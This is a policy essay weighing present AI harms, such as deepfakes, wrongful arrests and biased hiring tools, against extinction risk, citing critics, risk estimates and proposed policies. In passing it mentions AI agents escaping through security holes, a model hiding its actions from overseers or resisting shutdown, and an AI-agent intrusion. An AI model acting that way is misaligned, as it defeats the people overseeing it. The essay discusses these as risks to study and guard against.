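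In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) describes plans by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. Such a bill would take a great deal of staff time and many hearings.

Sanders, however, is a poor example of a distracted politician. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, and in December he called for a national halt to building data centres. Workers and the environment are two of the subjects Bender wants regulators to take up. In Sanders's case, at least, fear of superintelligence seems to come with a general distrust of AI companies, including over present harms.

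Some critics doubt that Congress needs new laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws. If they are right, the scarce resource is enforcement staff. Regulators have fixed numbers of lawyers and investigators, and an agency that assigned them to frontier models might drop cases about fraud or discrimination. Comparing agencies' caseloads before and after September 2026 would test Bender's claim more directly than counting bills.

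Political parties also have to choose what to campaign on. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), Bender and Hanna say that voters rejected the expansion of data centres in the November elections, and complain that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to AI safety advocates. Diversion would be much easier to see if those Democrats later promised rules for superintelligence and dropped proposals they had supported on data centres or automated dismissals.

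## Which harms should come first

A regulator with fifty investigators has to decide how many to assign to hiring software and how many to frontier models. There is little evidence so far that talk of extinction has drawn much attention or money away from present harms, but the regulator still has to make that choice, and the critics think most of the investigators should work on present harms. Counting bills and grants can't show whether the critics are right, because the answer depends partly on what people owe to those already harmed and partly on what they owe to everyone else.

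### What the critics want done

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, answered the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause three days after it appeared. They listed harms that the letter left out: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread oppressive ideas and pollute public information, and power is becoming concentrated among very few people. They wanted the law to hold builders accountable for what their products produce, and to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and clearly identify synthetic media.

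They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as immigrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either.

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues list similar harms: biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They also worry about people AI leaves out. In 2018 an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. Systems trained on such data will tend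 to work worst for people who are already poor. Their shorter article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, calls for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and for researchers to work with the communities that AI harms.

Parts of this programme need no new laws. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

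Whittaker puts more trust in trade unions than in regulators. In a discussion published as *The Futurist Summit*, she praised the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers had power because they could withhold work the studios needed. Immigrants at an automated border have no such power, so consulting them will achieve little unless the law requires someone to act on what they say.

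### How much is known about present harms

The evidence for some present harms is strong. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

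Other present harms are real, but nobody knows how common they are. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software misidentified them. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software. Critics are right that these arrests are documented and extinction is hypothetical, but a regulator can't tell from the known cases whether there are ten more victims or ten thousand.

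The harms that critics list have also changed. The 2023 statement mentions neither weapons nor data centres. In September 2026 Lennard complained that asking people to choose between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and "AI war machines". That month Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Richards and colleagues had already listed military misuse in 2023, warning that a flawed AI with a role in launching nuclear weapons could kill millions of people without being superintelligent.

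Once the list of harms includes autonomous weapons, the dispute is no longer between small, certain harms and one enormous, uncertain harm. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks catastrophe whether or not it could cause extinction. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argues that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss other dangers, such as economic or social destabilisation. That is also a forecast, so it needs the same kind of support that critics demand from those who warn about superintelligence.

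### Reasons to put present harms first

One reason to put present harms first is that they are known to be happening. A regulator who acts against sexual deepfakes knows that the victims exist, whereas money spent on preventing an AI takeover may turn out to have been spent on a threat that was never real.

Another argument is about fairness. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a Slate interview in which Whittaker objected that some arguments about existential risk imply that a risk isn't "big enough to care about" until it endangers the most privileged people. She said that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, and that the danger to them should count now.

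Risk advocates can reply that extinction would kill all of those people too, and that counting everyone equally doesn't favour the rich. This answers the charge that their arithmetic is biased, but not Whittaker's complaint about whose danger leads governments to act. Heads of government met at Bletchley Park to discuss losing control of AI, and nobody called a comparable summit about wrongful arrests.

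Fairness also gives victims a claim that people who merely face a risk do not have. If a company's product has injured someone, the company owes that person compensation, even if the same money could do more good elsewhere. This is a good argument for liability, but a weaker one about how a charity or government should divide its research budget, because the charity did not cause the injury.

Jecker and colleagues add that impartial counting is only one approach to ethics, and a characteristically Western one. They draw on the African idea of ubuntu, which can allow some partiality towards people alive today and may condemn sacrificing one person to help many. But they also cite a philosopher who finds that African thought tends to treat past, present and future generations as one community. People who hold this view have a strong reason to prevent the community from ending.

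The third reason is that people often know what to do about present harms. Since May 2026, American law has given online platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images posted without consent after receiving a valid request. Richards and colleagues point out that organisations already train staff and build software to stop phishing, and could do the same against manipulation by AI. They argue that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people doesn't lead to concrete measures.

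This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident listed precautions that would have made such a break-in less likely, so people know some ways to reduce the risk of losing control, though they still don't know how to control a system much more capable than themselves.

### One million people and eight billion

The case on the other side starts with scale. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, states a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Suppose that a harm will certainly happen to one million people. To find the chance of the same harm happening to all eight billion people that gives an equal expected number of victims, divide one number by the other:

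1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

Measured by expected deaths, extinction should count as worse than the certain deaths of a million people for anyone who puts its chance above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. A 1 in 8,000 chance is roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year.

Nearly everyone who has published an estimate is above that line, including the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who were among the least worried. But many present harms recur every year, so comparing yearly figures is fairer. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers and assumes a population of eight billion.

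| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% by 2100 | 30 million | 390,000 |
| Experts' median, 3% by 2100 | 240 million | 3.1 million |
| Hubinger, taken as 10% within ten years | 800 million | 80 million |

A harm that killed a million people every year would be worse than the risk of extinction on the superforecasters' figure, but not on the experts'. The choice of period therefore matters a great deal, and comparing a lifetime's risk of extinction with one year of present harm makes extinction look worse than it is.

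However, the comparison only works if the harms are equally bad, and none of the present harms described above kills a million people a year. If being the victim of a sexual deepfake is a hundredth as bad as dying, a million victims a year are equivalent to 10,000 deaths, far below even the superforecasters' 390,000. Many people would refuse to make that conversion. But anyone who ranks the two harms by expected numbers has to choose a conversion rate, and that rate may affect the ranking more than the probability does.

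Richards and colleagues compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. The calculation with eight billion people doesn't have this problem, because eight billion is finite and multiplying it by a small enough probability gives a small number. Price adds that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny".

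Richards and colleagues also argued that most AI researchers don't really accept the wager, because if they did, they would want governments to stop AI research or control it like nuclear weapons. That was a reasonable test of sincerity in 2023. Since then, many employees of AI companies have asked for help with slowing down, so some insiders now draw at least part of that conclusion.

Price shows only that the risk deserves serious attention. He cites emergency departments, which accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack can be fatal. But they also keep setting broken bones while they check everyone with chest pain. A low threshold for investigating a danger doesn't imply that the danger should come before everything else.

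### What the sum leaves out

First, the calculation leaves out how unreliable the probabilities are. If the superforecasters' figure is a hundred times too high, the true risk is 0.0038%, below the 0.0125% line. The figure could just as well be too low.

The sum also compares the sizes of two problems, but a funder needs to know how much good extra money would do. Suppose a grant would protect 200,000 of the million people. To do as much good by the same count, a grant for preventing extinction would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, such as from 0.38% to 0.3775%. No study could detect such a small change. The grant might even increase the risk. Many risk advocates think this happened when fear of uncontrolled AI helped to create OpenAI, which added a competitor to the AI race.

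The first few million dollars spent on a problem often achieve more than the next few million, because people try the most promising ideas first. Philanthropists already spend more on AI safety than on reducing present harms, so an extra dollar may achieve more if it goes to present harms. This favours the critics but doesn't prove them right, because preventing extinction could be so much more valuable that the extra dollar would still do more good on AI safety.

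Comparing expected numbers of victims also ignores how harm is distributed. A harm that is certain to affect a million people and a 1-in-8,000 risk shared by everyone have the same expected number of victims, but many people would think it worse for the million to bear all the harm, particularly if they were already poor. Those who think so might accept a somewhat larger total risk if everyone shared it equally.

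One reason to give extinction extra weight is that it is irreversible. A government that fails a million people can apologise, compensate them and change the law. After extinction, nobody is left to do any of that. Some present harms are also irreversible, since compensation cannot bring back someone killed by an autonomous weapon, but survivors can at least ban the weapon.

Richards and colleagues would rather wait for warning signs, such as the automation of AI's whole supply chain, than make extinction a priority now. Waiting is sensible if the response can be quick, but research on controlling advanced AI may take many years, so a sign that gives only a few months' notice would come too late.

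Finally, the sum includes only people alive today. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) opens with two quotations that show the disagreement about future generations. The philosopher William MacAskill writes, "Future people count." Émile Torres calls longtermism possibly the world's "most dangerous secular belief system". If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, extinction outweighs almost any present harm, even at a very low probability. Jecker and colleagues note that MacAskill himself accepts that longtermism can direct resources away from the global poor.

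Some critics reply that if AI eliminated humanity, the people who would otherwise have been born would not be wronged. Philosophers dispute this, but even if it is correct, harm to the eight billion people alive today would still count. The argument also doesn't apply to an existential catastrophe that leaves survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship enforced by AI, because future people would exist and suffer under it.

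Jecker and colleagues make a better argument when they appeal to consistency. Nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections might also threaten humanity, and they assume these are at least as likely as AI to do so. If so, halting AI while doing little about the other threats would make no sense. Risk advocates who put the chance of extinction by AI at 10% would reject that assumption, but those who put it at 0.1% should explain why AI deserves more attention than nuclear war.

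### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

All these comparisons depend on treating present harms and extinction as separate problems. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they may be connected. Most people who warn of existential risk from AI have described what she calls decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, ends humanity or ruins its future. She also describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

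Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer trust their governments or each other enough to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system in the story is superintelligent or has the goal of harming humanity.

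In her account, the harms make one another worse. For instance, mass unemployment leaves people angrier and easier to manipulate, and manipulated voters are less likely to agree on help for the unemployed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is an ambiguous example, because they mostly recovered, and connections between countries helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines. Her scenario shows how such a catastrophe could happen, but gives no reason to think it likely. It depends on many things going wrong together, so anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the argument about superintelligence should do the same for hers.

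If she is right, though, critics have a new reason to work on present harms, because doing so may prevent a catastrophe. Propaganda, mass unemployment and attacks on power grids would become higher priorities, because they weaken the institutions that a society needs in a crisis. The theft of an artist's work is unfair but unlikely to cause a civilisation to collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, and the people who suffer those harms would still have to rely on the argument from fairness.

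Kasirzadeh argues that the two kinds of risk need different institutions, and she proposes having both. For decisive risk, she recommends central oversight of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from bank to bank.

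### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the second kind of institution. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means preparing many parts of society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI in a few trusted hands.

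Fraud shows why these critics prefer resilience. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would rather stop fraud with email filters and other defences at the receiving end. Those defences also work against emails written by people or by another company's model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint and fails if one good model leaks.

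Downes also quotes Kapoor's objections that extraordinary intervention tends to restrict people because of harms that have not happened yet, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for any harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. Not all critics would agree with the first of these objections. Gebru's comparison with bridges implies permits, which restrict people because of harms that may never occur.

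Resilience is hard to achieve because it requires many more people to act, as Kapoor's side acknowledges. An AI company can add a safeguard to its model in a few weeks, while thousands of hospitals and power companies may take years to replace old software. The Knight essay attributes governments' reluctance to invest in resilience partly to the rigidity of the American federal government, but that rigidity is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time.

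The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both approaches. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, as a resilient organisation should. But OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better monitoring, which would surely have taken less effort than preparing every possible victim. Resilience also works best against damage that leaves most of society intact to respond. It would be much less useful against a machine that could overwhelm many defences at once, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a machine.

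### Measures that serve both aims

Price asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, and thinks the same community should work on them to avoid wasteful specialisation. Some policies would help with both. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, look for measures worth taking despite uncertainty about the danger. They find it unclear how much automated AI research would speed up progress or create severe risks, but still think governments should make some preparations.

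Incident reporting is a good candidate. Newspapers had to count wrongful arrests because there was no official register. A duty to report these arrests, and warning signs like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack, would give regulators earlier notice of both kinds of harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly in terms of catastrophe and loss of control, so a company would not have to report that its software had led to a wrongful arrest.

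An auditor of hiring software compares how often it rejects different groups of applicants, while an auditor of a frontier model may test whether it hides its actions from its overseers. The same expert probably can't do both jobs. But both auditors need access to the system, independence from the company and permission to publish their findings, and one law could guarantee all three.

It would also need enforcement. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so many of the others may have concluded they didn't need an audit.

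Better computer security has fewer drawbacks. It protects patients' records from criminals, makes it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model, and closes some of the holes that an AI agent might use to escape. Richards and colleagues include cybersecurity among the present problems that a focus on extinction might neglect, but improving it reduces both present harms and the risk of extinction.

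Liability helps with present harms and with accidents that fall short of catastrophe. It works less well as the damage grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no courts would remain after human extinction. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for a smaller accident if it shows that the company risked a much larger one. Victims of a break-in by AI agents might then receive more than they lost, and companies would have a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could sue over afterward.

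Richards and colleagues claim that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Security work supports this claim to some extent, since it prevents thefts today and may prevent something worse later. But reducing bias in a hiring tool doesn't show whether a model will resist shutdown, and an engineer who spends the year on hiring tools can't spend it on that problem. The claim therefore holds only for work that serves both aims.

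### Where the aims conflict

Some conflicts, such as the one over open model weights, will remain whatever governments fund. Richards and colleagues accept that limiting the release of weights makes sense if the goal is to prevent an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but they warn that such limits could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Gebru and colleagues asked for more disclosure for similar reasons, while someone who fears superintelligence may not want companies to publish the design of their best models.

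Concern about present harms can lead critics to support or oppose limits on open AI models. People who make sexual images of children often use openly available image generators, because they can remove the safeguards and nobody can cut off their access. A critic who cares mainly about those children may therefore want tighter control of open models, while one who cares mainly about monopoly wants looser control. Governments could treat an image generator differently from a model that can help to design a pathogen, but they would still have to decide which rules apply to which models.

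Someone would also have to enforce controls on advanced AI. A treaty to stop superintelligence would need inspectors, limits on computer chips and penalties for governments that cheat. Gebru and colleagues already object that AI gives too much power to too few people, and a small group of approved companies and security agencies might make that worse. Those who fear superintelligence can reply that the companies are concentrating power anyway, and that a treaty would at least involve governments that voters can remove. That reply works for democracies, but a treaty would also need China, where voters cannot remove the government.

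A halt to development would be the most divisive measure. It could prevent companies from building a system they can't control, and might give legislators time to write rules for the systems that already exist. But it would delay benefits. Jecker and colleagues mention two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers discovered with AI and that kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. Governments could exempt medical research, although it may be hard to tell in advance which projects are dangerous.

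A halt to training new models would do very little about many present harms. Programs that make sexual deepfakes, facial recognition systems and software that rejects job applicants already exist, and their owners could keep using them during a halt. Critics who joined a campaign for a halt would have to insist on rules for existing systems in return for their support. Risk advocates would then have to decide whether to delay a halt until legislators had agreed on those rules.
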